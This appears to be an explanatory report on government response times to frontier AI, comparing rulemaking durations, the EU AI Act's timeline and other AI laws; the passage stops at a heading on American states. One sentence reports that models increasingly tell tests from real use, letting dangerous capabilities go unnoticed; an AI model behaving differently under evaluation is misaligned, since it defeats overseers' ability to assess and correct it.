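# Government Response Times and the Pace of Frontier AI Development

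## What does it mean for a government to respond too slowly?

Governments mostly regulate a technology after people have begun to use it. An agency can write binding rules under powers granted by statute (rulemaking), a legislature can pass a new law, or several states can sign an agreement. Lawyers and officials have complained for at least forty years that these processes take too long. People now often make the same complaint about artificial intelligence (AI), because the most capable AI systems improve noticeably within months.

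Whether a government has responded too slowly depends on what one measures. The same statute looks quick if one counts from the day a bill reaches parliament, and slow if one counts from the first harm. *Response latency* means the time from an event that calls for a government response to the day a binding response takes effect. Speeches, consultations and voluntary pledges do not count as binding responses.

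### Three lags and a deadline

Response latency has three parts. The *detection lag* runs from the event until someone able to act has reliable evidence of it. The *decision lag* runs from then until the adoption of a law, rule or agreement. The *implementation lag* runs from adoption until the duties apply and authorities can enforce them.

The European Union's AI Act shows how much the choice of interval matters. The European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI, as Emborg recounts in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and negotiators were still disputing how to cover such models in December 2023. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in Liu (2026), *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*. The response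 time is more than five years measured from the proposal, three years and eight months from ChatGPT's release, and well under three years from the end of the negotiations.

Friedman's (1948) *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* similarly divides the delay in any action to steady an economy into the time before officials recognise the need, the time before they act, and the time before the action has effects. The last interval ends later than the implementation lag, because a duty can apply for months before it changes anyone's conduct. A policy that is quick to adopt may be slow to work. A central bank can buy securities promptly, but Friedman expected the effects to come late, whereas public spending is slow to start and creates jobs almost at once. A late response could also do damage, since a deficit meant to fight a slump might arrive during the recovery and amplify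 the next swing.

Latency alone cannot show that a government is too slow. Five years is fast enough for a danger that is ten years off. The missing quantity is *warning time*, which runs from a *milestone*, an observable event or measured level that marks a stage of development, to the point by which a response must be in effect to do its job. A response is in time only if

> warning time ≥ detection lag + decision lag + implementation lag.

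Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard must be in force within 18 months of a milestone. Officials learn of the milestone after 3 months, the legislature takes another 12 months to act, and the duties apply 6 months later. The safeguard therefore takes effect after 21 months, which is 3 months late. If the developer had reported the milestone on the day it happened, the safeguard would have been on time.

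A rule that arrives on time can still fail if it is badly drafted or not enforced. The deadline is also hard to estimate, and it depends on the rule's purpose. A rule requiring developers to secure a model against theft must apply before the theft, while a rule on compensation for victims can still help after the harm.

A government that fails the test can shorten the lags or lengthen the warning time. Emborg describes this as a choice between faster oversight and slower development or deployment. Emborg considers faster oversight less controversial and more clearly within legislators' control, but objects to ruling out the other option.

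One way to shorten the lags is to decide early. Friedman favoured automatic reactions, such as tax receipts that fall by themselves in a slump, because nobody has to recognise the slump first. A *conditional rule* applies similar reasoning to regulation. Legislators or regulators adopt it now, but its duties begin only when a stated condition is met. The *trigger* is the condition, together with how it is measured and the body that certifies it. Deciding early still leaves some delay. Friedman observed that even when officials have settled a tax change in advance, they must still inform taxpayers, circulate forms and give people time to adjust.

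### The AI side of the comparison

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing images and operating a computer. The set of frontier models changes whenever better ones appear, so legislators who want to regulate frontier models need a stand-in that officials can measure, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

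*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. An event that calls for a government response may therefore happen inside a company well before outsiders see any sign of it.

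*AI research automation* is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. It ranges from writing part of the code for an experiment to planning, running and interpreting experiments with little human help. According to a table by Bengio and colleagues, the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon list AI self-improvement or automated AI research as a hazard to monitor, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

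An *intelligence explosion* is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The idea is that AI systems doing AI research produce better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI speeds up AI research. An intelligence explosion would give governments less warning, while parliaments would still work to the same schedule.

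### The pacing problem

The *pacing problem* is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. The worry dates back to at least 1986, when the US Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, wrote that technological change was outpacing the legal structure around it. The phrase "pacing problem" is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert 2011), a volume that grew out of a "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University. Andrew Askland's introduction uses the example of privacy law, where regulators write rules for information technology as it exists at the time, and the technology then changes in ways the rules' wording doesn't cover.

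The Delaney Clause is a well-documented example of a slow response in food law. Congress passed it in 1958 to ban any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon suspected that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts ruled that only Congress could change the outdated text, and Congress didn't do so until 1996. Most of that delay was decision lag, since the evidence had been available for decades.

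Authors differ over what counts as a "pacing problem." Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, thinks it normal for rules to trail inventions and reserves the term for an unreasonable lag. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) defines it as innovation *increasingly* outrunning the law, which means that the gap must be widening. A single slow statute can be evidence of an unreasonable lag, but it takes a trend across many statutes to show that the gap is growing.

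Some delay is also deliberate. Margan points out that regulators wait because they must balance public protection against innovation, and because many new technologies fail before anyone needs to regulate them. This kind of waiting lets regulators gather evidence, and it becomes a failure only when it uses up the warning time.

A more basic objection is that many new technologies call for no new law at all. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, complained that people who say the law cannot "keep up" seldom define what they mean. The law of murder, for example, already covers killing with a newly designed device. Bennett Moses did not deny that real gaps occur, and the later article *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) says that technological change often gives rise to legal problems. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes much further. It argues that breakthroughs provoke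 wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting statutes protect established firms and suppress experiments, even though the general tools of the common law (the law that judges develop case by case) were already available.

Where existing law already imposes binding duties, response latency is zero. This argument works best for harms that a court can trace and remedy afterwards. Bengio and colleagues find it uncertain whether existing liability law is adequate for general-purpose AI, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders and users. The argument is weaker still for harms so large that no defendant could pay for them.

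### Collingridge's dilemma

The pacing problem concerns relative speed, while Collingridge's dilemma, also called the dilemma of control, concerns when people can know a technology's effects and when they can control it. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on they can change it, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

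*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's own example of the car. In 1908 the car's design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. The harms are now well known, but the car is hard to change because so many other technologies depend on it.

A technology that spread over fifty years could present the same dilemma, so the dilemma does not depend on speed. But it does complicate the warning-time test. The detection lag is long because effects take time to show, and during that time the implementation lag grows as more people and firms build on the technology. A government that waits for better evidence may therefore take longer to put its rule into effect.

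Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling find that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage much less with the remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. Croy is sceptical because making decisions easy to correct costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires some of the foresight that Collingridge said nobody has. Croy thinks foresight comes in degrees. For example, the effects of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to predict than those of the car in 1908. Frontier AI probably falls between the two, since researchers have named many of its dangers in advance but disagree about how large and how near they are.

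### Two recent accounts of the gap

Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A policy can therefore be out of date by the time it takes effect. As an example, they cite some current rules that place extra duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold of training computation. Developers have since made large gains by letting models compute for longer while they answer, a technique called inference-time scaling. This can make a model more capable without bringing it any closer to the threshold.

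US air-quality law also shows that a rule can meet its deadline and still regulate the wrong quantity. In 1990 Congress tied a series of increasingly strict duties to the ozone standard then in force. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency changed both the strictness and the form of that standard, and the series no longer made sense.

The *International AI Safety Report* also describes an "evidence dilemma", which is closely related to Collingridge's. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to harm. Part of the difficulty is that developers know things about their models that governments do not, including the results of internal tests. Developers can also miss a dangerous capability before release, because models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

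Liu divides "governance lag" into three parts, writing about robots rather than frontier models. *Observational lag* is the time before deployment and its effects become reliably visible. *Institutional lag* is the time between a verified signal and a substantive response, and *distributive lag* is the delay before support reaches the workers or regions affected. In Liu's example, mobile robots take over transport inside a warehouse while the staff continue picking and packing. Everyone still has a job, so employment statistics don't show that the work has changed.

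Observational lag is close to detection lag. Institutional lag can end sooner than decision lag, because Liu counts the opening of a formal regulatory review as a substantive response, even though a review is not binding. Distributive lag has no counterpart in the warning-time test, which ends on the day duties apply. Liu also warns that officials may respond quickly to the deployments they can see and still miss most of what is happening if only a small share is reported. Internal deployment creates the same risk for frontier AI.

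### What to count

The number of models developers release while a legislature passes one law is easy to count but hard to interpret as a measure of the mismatch. A developer's *release interval*, the time between one public model release and its next, depends on marketing as well as research, and a company can ship the same advance as one model or as four models at different prices. The count also leaves out internal deployment and gains that arrive without a larger model. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from refinements after initial training and from extra computation during use. A single law can also cover many releases. For example, a duty to report serious incidents can apply to the tenth model as well as to the first.

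A government's lag is better measured by how much AI capabilities change during it than by how many models are released. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents, systems that act with limited human oversight, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, which is at least a threefold rise. These figures describe 2025 and newer models have passed them, but they illustrate the method. If the length of task triples every year, it grows by a factor of 3^L over a lag of L years. A rule that legislators designed around half-hour tasks would, after two years, take effect when agents can handle tasks of four and a half hours. After six months, the figure would be about 52 minutes, which the drafters might well have allowed for.

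The calculation assumes steady growth, which may not continue, and it tracks only one ability. AI performance is uneven across tasks, and test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice. The measure of AI progress therefore has to suit the rule. The length of programming task that an agent can finish is somewhat relevant to a rule about automated hacking, but barely relevant to a rule about chatbots that manipulate their users.

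## How long does an agency take to write a binding rule?

An agency that already has rulemaking power does not have to wait for a new law. In the United States, it usually writes a rule through the "notice and comment" procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment, and then publishes a final rule with its reasons. The time this takes is mostly decision lag, because the agency generally knows about the problem before it starts, and the duties can apply soon after it finishes.

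The timing depends partly on the wording of the statute that authorizes the rule. If Congress writes that an agency "must" issue a rule, people harmed by a delay can sue, whereas "may" lets the agency decide when to act and whether to act at all. Studies of rulemaking exclude the time Congress spent on the statute, so an agency that still lacked the power to regulate AI would need longer than those studies report.

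### From first draft to court

According to *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, every agency writes rules in three phases. It initiates the rule, develops a proposal and develops the final version. In the first phase, officials gather information, outline the options and ask managers to approve the project. Officials told GAO that this phase has no definite length and sometimes takes up a large part of the process.

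The agency then drafts the rule and a preamble explaining the reasons for it. Economists, lawyers and technical staff analyse the rule's costs, paperwork and effects on small businesses. GAO timed 16 rules, and its figures imply an average of about 2.6 years from the start of work to the published proposal. Some agencies also consult the public before drafting, through an advance notice of proposed rulemaking.

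If the rule is significant, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews both the draft proposal and the final version before the agency publishes them. A presidential order generally gives OIRA 90 days for each review. Between 1999 and 2015, outside presidential transitions, final-stage reviews averaged 48 days for economically significant rules (those with a yearly effect on the economy of $100 million or more), according to Public Citizen's *Shining a Light on the “Midnight Rule” Boogeyman* (2016).

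Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), a post on an environmental law blog, put formal OIRA review at only 3–9% of the total time agencies took over economically significant rules in five sample years. That figure doesn't capture all of OIRA's influence, because its staff can get involved informally much earlier and agencies may spend extra time preparing a draft that will survive the review.

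The agency next publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and waits for comments. The wait varies a lot. American Action Forum's *On Midnight Regulation* (2016) contrasts the Clean Power Plan, whose comment period lasted just over five months, with an efficiency rule for washing machines that went from proposal to final publication in a little over three months at the end of the Clinton administration.

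After the comment period closes, the agency responds to the significant comments, revises the rule, and repeats the internal and White House reviews. In GAO's 16 cases, going from proposal to final rule took about 1.6 years on average. The APA then generally requires at least 30 days between publication and the rule taking effect.

Opponents can challenge the finished rule in court, where judges may set it aside as "arbitrary or capricious". A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the rule, so its duties can apply while the case continues. But an agency that loses may have to repeat much of the work. The prospect of a lawsuit also slows the earlier steps, because the agency writes the proposal and the preamble to hold up in court.

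### Why the studies disagree

Three widely used estimates of the length of the whole process range from 13 months to more than four years. One comes from GAO's review. Another comes from *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) by Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants faster regulation. The third comes from a study by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that sees too few barriers to new rules. The Public Citizen and Cato studies estimate when work began using the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of rules in preparation.

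| Study | Rules counted | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 16 major or other significant rules, January 2006 to May 2008 | Agency's best estimate of when it initiated the rule | Publication of final rule | Mean of just over 4 years |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules, from more than 20 years of agenda data | Around first listing in the agenda | Completion of rule | Mean of 2.4 years |
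| Cato Institute | 361 major, economically significant rules, 2005 to 2014 | First listing in the agenda | Publication of final rule | Median of 401 days |

Much of the gap between Public Citizen's and Cato's figures comes from the choice of average. A few rules take many years, which raises the mean but barely moves the median. In Cato's sample of 361 rules, six took more than ten years and another 34 took more than five. Those 40 rules took at least 230 years in total, which adds more than seven months to the sample's mean. In the same sample, 167 rules took less than a year.

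The two groups also treated rules issued very quickly differently. Cato included 22 rules that agencies had issued without a proposal and before they appeared in the agenda. Without them, its median rises only to 440 days. Public Citizen excluded such rules, at least in its companion report on "midnight" rules, and American Action Forum objected that excluding them inflated the average. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, the mean is 197 days with such rules and 376 days without them.

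American Action Forum also complained that Public Citizen started the clock three months before a rule's first listing and assumed that the agenda came out every April and October. The spring 2013 edition appeared in July. These choices probably add three to six months to a typical duration, too little to explain the whole difference from Cato.

GAO's figure is higher partly because it includes work that agencies can do before they list a rule in the agenda. The sample also affects the figure. GAO picked two rules from each of eight offices, six of which dealt with health, safety or the environment, and warned that the sample did not represent all agencies. One Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on drug labels took almost 14 years, and without it the mean falls to about 3.6 years. GAO gave the range as about one year to nearly 14, although one of its cases, a Securities and Exchange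 Commission (SEC) rule on electronic shareholder forums, took eight months.

The studies agree much more closely on which agencies are slow. In GAO's sample, the SEC averaged just over a year per rule, the Department of Transportation just over three, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) five and a half, and the FDA seven. Cato found that the agency running Medicare typically needs just over a year and the EPA's air office two and a half. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, took about a decade per rule in Cato's data and 12.5 years in Public Citizen's. OSHA's silica dust rule took more than 19 years.

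A rule on the safety of frontier models would probably resemble the EPA's rules more than Medicare's, because it would be technically difficult and well-funded companies might oppose it. Two and a half to five and a half years is therefore a better starting guess than Cato's 13 months, unless the government makes the rule a priority.

If the length of tasks that AI agents can finish keeps tripling every year, as in the earlier example, it will grow about 3.3-fold during a rulemaking of Cato's median length, 14-fold during one of Public Citizen's average length, and 81-fold over four years.

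It is less clear whether rulemaking has been getting slower. Public Citizen reported that economically significant rules finished in 2015 took an average of 3.4 years, and those finished in early 2016 took 3.8. But an administration that finishes its oldest projects before leaving office will raise the average for that year, even if no agency has slowed down. All three studies also count only finished rules, so they omit projects that agencies abandoned.

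### The dispute over ossification

Many American administrative lawyers believe that courts, presidents and Congress have placed so many demands on rulemaking that agencies can no longer regulate in a reasonable time. They call this "ossification". Thomas McGarity popularized the term in a 1992 article and blamed much of the problem on "hard look" review, under which judges expect agencies to explain their decisions in detail, consider alternatives and justify changes in policy.

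*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examines the notice-and-comment rules that the Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990, comparing those from before 1976 with later ones. If the thesis were right, the later period should show fewer rules, more abandoned proposals and longer delays.

The department's output rose by more than half, and it turned almost the same share of its proposals into final rules in both periods, about 89% and 88%. But the share it finished within 200 days fell from about 80% before 1976 to about 40% afterwards. It still finished 65% of the later proposals within a year and about 90% within two. Fewer than 1% of all the rules took five years or more.

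Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for widespread ossification was mixed and fairly weak. They also thought some of the extra time might have been worthwhile. National Park Service final rules grew from an average of 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency had begun to answer comments properly. A typical rule from 1959 stated only that officials had considered all relevant matters.

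In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce's (2012) first objection was that Yackee and Yackee timed rules from the published proposal, when agencies do much of their work before that because courts reject weak proposals. Pierce cites a study of 90 EPA rulemakings by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, which found an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half after it. The EPA also kept revising many of these rules for years after publishing them, in response to petitions and lawsuits.

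Pierce used that ratio to estimate that most of the Interior Department's rules took six to eight years in total, which is too high. The ratio comes from EPA rules on toxic air pollution, which are among the harder rules to write, and Pierce applied it to a two-year wait when most of the Interior rules had needed less than one year. A one-year wait would give a total of about 3.7 years, and even that assumes Interior's proposals were as hard to prepare as the EPA's.

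Pierce's second objection is stronger. Pierce says the thesis was only ever about rules that cause high-stakes controversy, roughly the hundred economically significant ones each year. The speed of thousands of routine rules is not evidence of how long those take. Pierce admitted that nobody had yet studied a large set of economically significant rules systematically. Cato later did, and 46% of the rules in its sample took less than a year, so high stakes alone do not make a rule slow. The long durations cluster in agencies such as OSHA and the EPA, whose rules tend to be contested and to depend on difficult science.

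Pierce also doubted that 1976 was the right dividing line, because appeals courts were already making heavy demands before then and the Supreme Court removed some of those demands in 1973 and 1978. If so, comparing the periods before and after 1976 would miss part of the effect.

Neither side can settle how long is too long for a rulemaking to take. Yackee and Yackee suggested calling rulemaking ossified if most rules take more than two years. Pierce (2014), in a summary of *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, proposed judging agencies by whether they meet Congress's deadlines or by the views of experts in each agency's field. For AI, the warning time is a more useful standard than any of these.

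Procedure isn't the only cause of delay. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking*, an analysis of more than 11,000 rules from 150 bureaus, found evidence that agencies choose their pace for political reasons, hurrying to finish a rule while Congress, the president and the courts are friendly and waiting when they are not. Simpler procedures would do little to reduce that kind of delay.

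### Rules without prior notice

Agencies can sometimes issue a rule without first publishing a proposal. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) used a random sample to estimate that agencies did this for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules issued from 2003 to 2010. An earlier GAO review found that they did so for 18% of major rules in 1997.

Agencies most often justify skipping notice and comment with the APA's "good cause" exception, which they used for 77% of the major rules that skipped this step. The exception requires an agency to find that notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Notice may be impracticable because a statutory deadline is too close, unnecessary because Congress has already prescribed the rule's content, or contrary to the public interest in an emergency.

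Many of these are interim final rules, which generally take effect immediately and invite comments afterwards. The Obama administration used one in July 2010 to require health plans to cover preventive care, four months after the Affordable Care Act became law. But agencies often don't follow up on the comments they request. GAO examined 123 major rules issued without a proposal. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 of them, but for 26 of those they neither responded to the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. One of the 26 defined a pre-existing medical condition and drew 4,627 comments.

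Using the exception also carries a legal risk. The agency must state in the rule why it has good cause, and courts judge those reasons on the facts of each case. If a court rejects them, it can set aside even a sensible rule, and the agency may have to go back and publish a proposal. An agency responding to a sudden AI incident could plausibly claim an emergency. That claim would be harder to make about a danger that researchers had been describing for years, because the agency would have had time to consult.

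An agency that skips the separate proposal stage still has to draft the rule. In one case from GAO's 2009 sample, the FDA published the proposed and final versions of a rule on ozone-depleting substances on the same day, but it took 11 months to reach that point.

Political priority can also speed up the ordinary route. Between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012, agencies completed 61 major rules under the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis. Cato takes this as proof that regulators can move fast when they want to. But giving some rules priority can leave others waiting for years. Dodd-Frank called for more than 400 rules within a year, and agencies had written only 224 of them by May 2023, according to *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu 2025).

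### Do deadlines help?

If Congress sets no timetable, the APA requires only that an agency act "within a reasonable time", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. Congress can set a fixed date instead, but agencies often miss it. Gersen and O'Connell, cited by Wu, found that agencies finished 386 days late on average, and 508 days late for significant actions. The EPA missed its deadline for 256 of 338 actions that the Clean Air Act required. Across the government, agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines between 1995 and 2014 and met fewer than half, according to the R Street Institute's *Study: Agencies miss rulemaking deadlines half the time*.

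A deadline can speed up a rule even if the agency misses it. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that deadlines generally speed agencies up, but only modestly. Congress tends to set deadlines for more important rules, which may take longer anyway. Some of the speedup may come from skipping consultation, since rules with deadlines are more likely to be interim final rules.

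In *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, Lavertu and Yackee (2014) measured whether agencies finished proposed rules and how far they missed their own forecasts. The R Street Institute (2018) summarises them as arguing that deadlines increase delay, because agencies facing one set overly optimistic target dates and then miss them. But an agency can work faster because of a deadline and still finish later than it predicted, so missed forecasts don't show that deadlines slow rulemaking.

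Courts have limited power to enforce a deadline. Someone harmed by the delay can sue, but a lawsuit takes time, and a court order can't supply missing staff or data. An agency that misses its deadline normally keeps the power to issue the rule, since otherwise an agency that never wanted to regulate could avoid doing so by being late. Congress can also write a default rule that applies if the agency fails to act. Wu instead proposes rewarding agencies that finish a rule on time by having courts review it less strictly, or not at all. A hurried agency would make more mistakes, however, and judges would catch fewer of them. Wu thinks this tradeoff makes most sense when speed matters and an agency is short of resources, and that it may never be right when Congress and the agency want different things.

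### What AI drafting could shorten

These studies all cover rules that agencies finished by 2016, before language models could draft long legal documents. Such models could help with much of the work of rulemaking. McGarity thought that assembling the record and writing the preambles might take the most time, and much of that is reading and writing. A model can also sort thousands of comments and draft replies. The National Park Service wrote nearly 6,000 words summarising and answering comments on one 1986 rule about signs and structures in a Washington park.

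Even with faster drafting, the other steps would take about as long as before. Officials would still have to collect new measurements, consult experts, settle disputes with other agencies and get approval from political appointees. Legal Planet points out that there is no hard evidence on how much each cause contributes to delay. Without that evidence, it is difficult to predict how much time faster drafting would save.

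Even if an agency writes every document instantly, the waiting periods can add up to about six months. The total is 186 days if the agency allows 60 days for comments, each of the two White House reviews takes 48 days, and the rule takes effect 30 days after publication. Agencies could reduce this with a shorter comment period or quicker reviews, but those are choices about consultation and oversight that better software doesn't make for them.

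Using AI to draft rules faster could also create work at other stages. Companies and campaigners can use the same tools to send longer and more technical comments, and courts expect agencies to answer every material point. If an agency's staff have not checked the analysis behind an AI-written preamble, defending the rule in court could take up the time they saved on drafting.

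## How long does it take to pass an AI law and bring it into force?

Before 2024, few legislatures had given any agency specific powers over frontier models, so most governments that wanted to regulate these models had to pass a law first. The rulemaking studies don't cover that stage.

The table below shows how long nine AI measures took to be adopted and how long after adoption their duties applied. Most rows start with a formal proposal because official records don't show when officials first had reliable evidence, so the first interval usually underestimates decision lag. European and American laws count as adopted when they were signed, and Chinese rules when they were issued.

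| Measure | Clock starts | Adopted | Start to adoption | Duties apply | Adoption to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 38 months | Stand-alone: originally 2 August 2026, now 2 December 2027. In products: originally 2 August 2027, now 2 August 2028 | Stand-alone: originally 26 months, now 42. In products: originally 38 months, now 50 |
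| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 38 months | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 14 months; 26 for fines |
| EU amendment of 2026 | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 | 8 months | In force 27 July 2026 | 19 days |
| EU "nudification" ban | Grok scandal, December 2025 | 8 July 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 2 December 2026 | 5 months |
| California SB 53 | Bill introduced, 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 9 months | 1 January 2026 | 3 months |
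| New York RAISE Act | Bill introduced, March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months | 1 January 2027 | 12 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | Bill sent to governor, 26 June 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 10 days (governor's decision only) | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | 6 months; 18 for frameworks and audits |
| China, deep-synthesis rules | Draft, 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 months | 10 January 2023 | 7 weeks |
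| China, generative AI measures | Draft, 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 3 months | 15 August 2023 | 5 weeks |

If the length of tasks that AI agents can finish triples every year, as in the earlier example, it would grow about 32-fold between the AI Act's proposal and its signing, and about threefold between SB 53's introduction and the day it took effect.

### How the AI Act's first draft missed general-purpose models

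The European Commission published a white paper on AI regulation in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), a study of the Act, treats the early consultation as a sign of forward thinking.

The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, placed duties on a list of high-risk uses and left almost all others alone. A company selling software to predict whether an offender would commit another crime would have known that the duties applied, because that use was on the list. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the duties would generally not have applied to its developer. If another firm built the model into a tool for screening job applications, that firm would have been responsible for the quality of training data it had probably never seen.

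The draft included a way to update the list. Under EU law, the Commission can change non-essential parts of a statute through a "delegated act", which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council of national ministers objects. But the draft let the Commission change only the uses listed under existing headings, such as law enforcement, as Emborg explains in the Verfassungsblog article. Parliament wanted to let it add headings too. Even that wouldn't have let the Commission add the missing rules, which concerned a kind of model rather than a kind of use.

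Officials noticed the gap on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT drew wide attention to it. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, circulated the first clause on such AI, which would have exempted it from the Act. The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 included duties for general-purpose systems, Parliament added its own version in June 2023, and the two sides reached a deal in December 2023. The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations must generally also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can change that threshold by delegated act.

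EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, dates the Act 13 June 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Negotiators could move that quickly because they already had a bill to add to. If the Commission had started drafting only when ChatGPT appeared, and the process had again taken 38 months, the Act would have arrived in early 2026. Starting early probably saved more than a year, even though the early draft missed the most important development in its field.

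The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models then took effect in stages. The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking them until August 2026. As adopted, the Act also gave developers until August 2027 to make models already on the market comply.

### How the EU postponed its own deadline

In late 2025 the technical standards that companies would use to comply with the high-risk rules were still not ready. On 19 November the Commission proposed an amendment, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", under which the high-risk duties would start once the standards and other support were available, or on a final date at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic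 service, the EEAS.

The amendment moved quickly by EU standards. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament passed the final text on 16 June (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July. It appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, nine days before the first high-risk duties were due to start (ComplexDiscovery, *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*, 2026).

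That deadline put pressure on everyone to finish, since many legislators thought companies could not yet meet the duties they would otherwise have faced. The decision came quickly, but it delayed the high-risk rules. They will now apply to stand-alone systems six years and seven months after the 2021 proposal, and to AI in products seven years and three months after it.

A delay of this kind can cancel out much of the benefit of legislating early. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) presents a simulation based on the AI Act's original timetable, in which the Act enters into force about 610 days after ChatGPT's release and is then rolled out over two years. Starting a year earlier reduces the simulated burden on society by 64.2%, while cutting the roll-out to one year reduces it by 30.3%. Legislating a year sooner therefore seems about twice as effective as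 shortening the roll-out by a year.

Most of that difference comes from the simulation's assumption that the midpoint of the institutional response falls halfway through the roll-out. Legislating a year sooner therefore brings the midpoint forward by a year, while shortening the roll-out by a year brings it forward by only six months. For each month that the midpoint moves, the two strategies do almost equally well. On the same assumption, the amendment's 16-month extension for stand-alone systems delays the midpoint by eight months, two-thirds of what legislating a year earlier would have gained.

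### The ban on "nudification" apps

The same amendment contained a new ban on non-consensual intimate deepfakes made with AI, which shows how quickly the EU can respond to a specific harm. In December 2025 people began using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Under pressure, xAI restricted the feature to paying subscribers, and later blocked it for all users in places where such images are illegal. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that the research group AI Forensics found users could still get around the restrictions.

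Some governments could act without a new law. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked access to Grok, and authorities in France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened investigations. But on 11 March 2026 the Commission confirmed that EU law did not ban AI systems capable of producing sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. France and Spain pushed for the amendment to include an explicit ban. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026).

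The ban applied from 2 December 2026, between 11 and 12 months after the scandal began. Detection lag was very short because the images were public and easy to recognise. Decision lag was short largely because the Commission had proposed the amendment for other reasons a month before the scandal, and legislators could add the ban to it. A separate proposal would have had to go through the whole procedure.

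Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU when the ban came into force, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge enforcement, and enforcing the ban is harder when the people responsible are difficult to find or operate from abroad.

### Three American states

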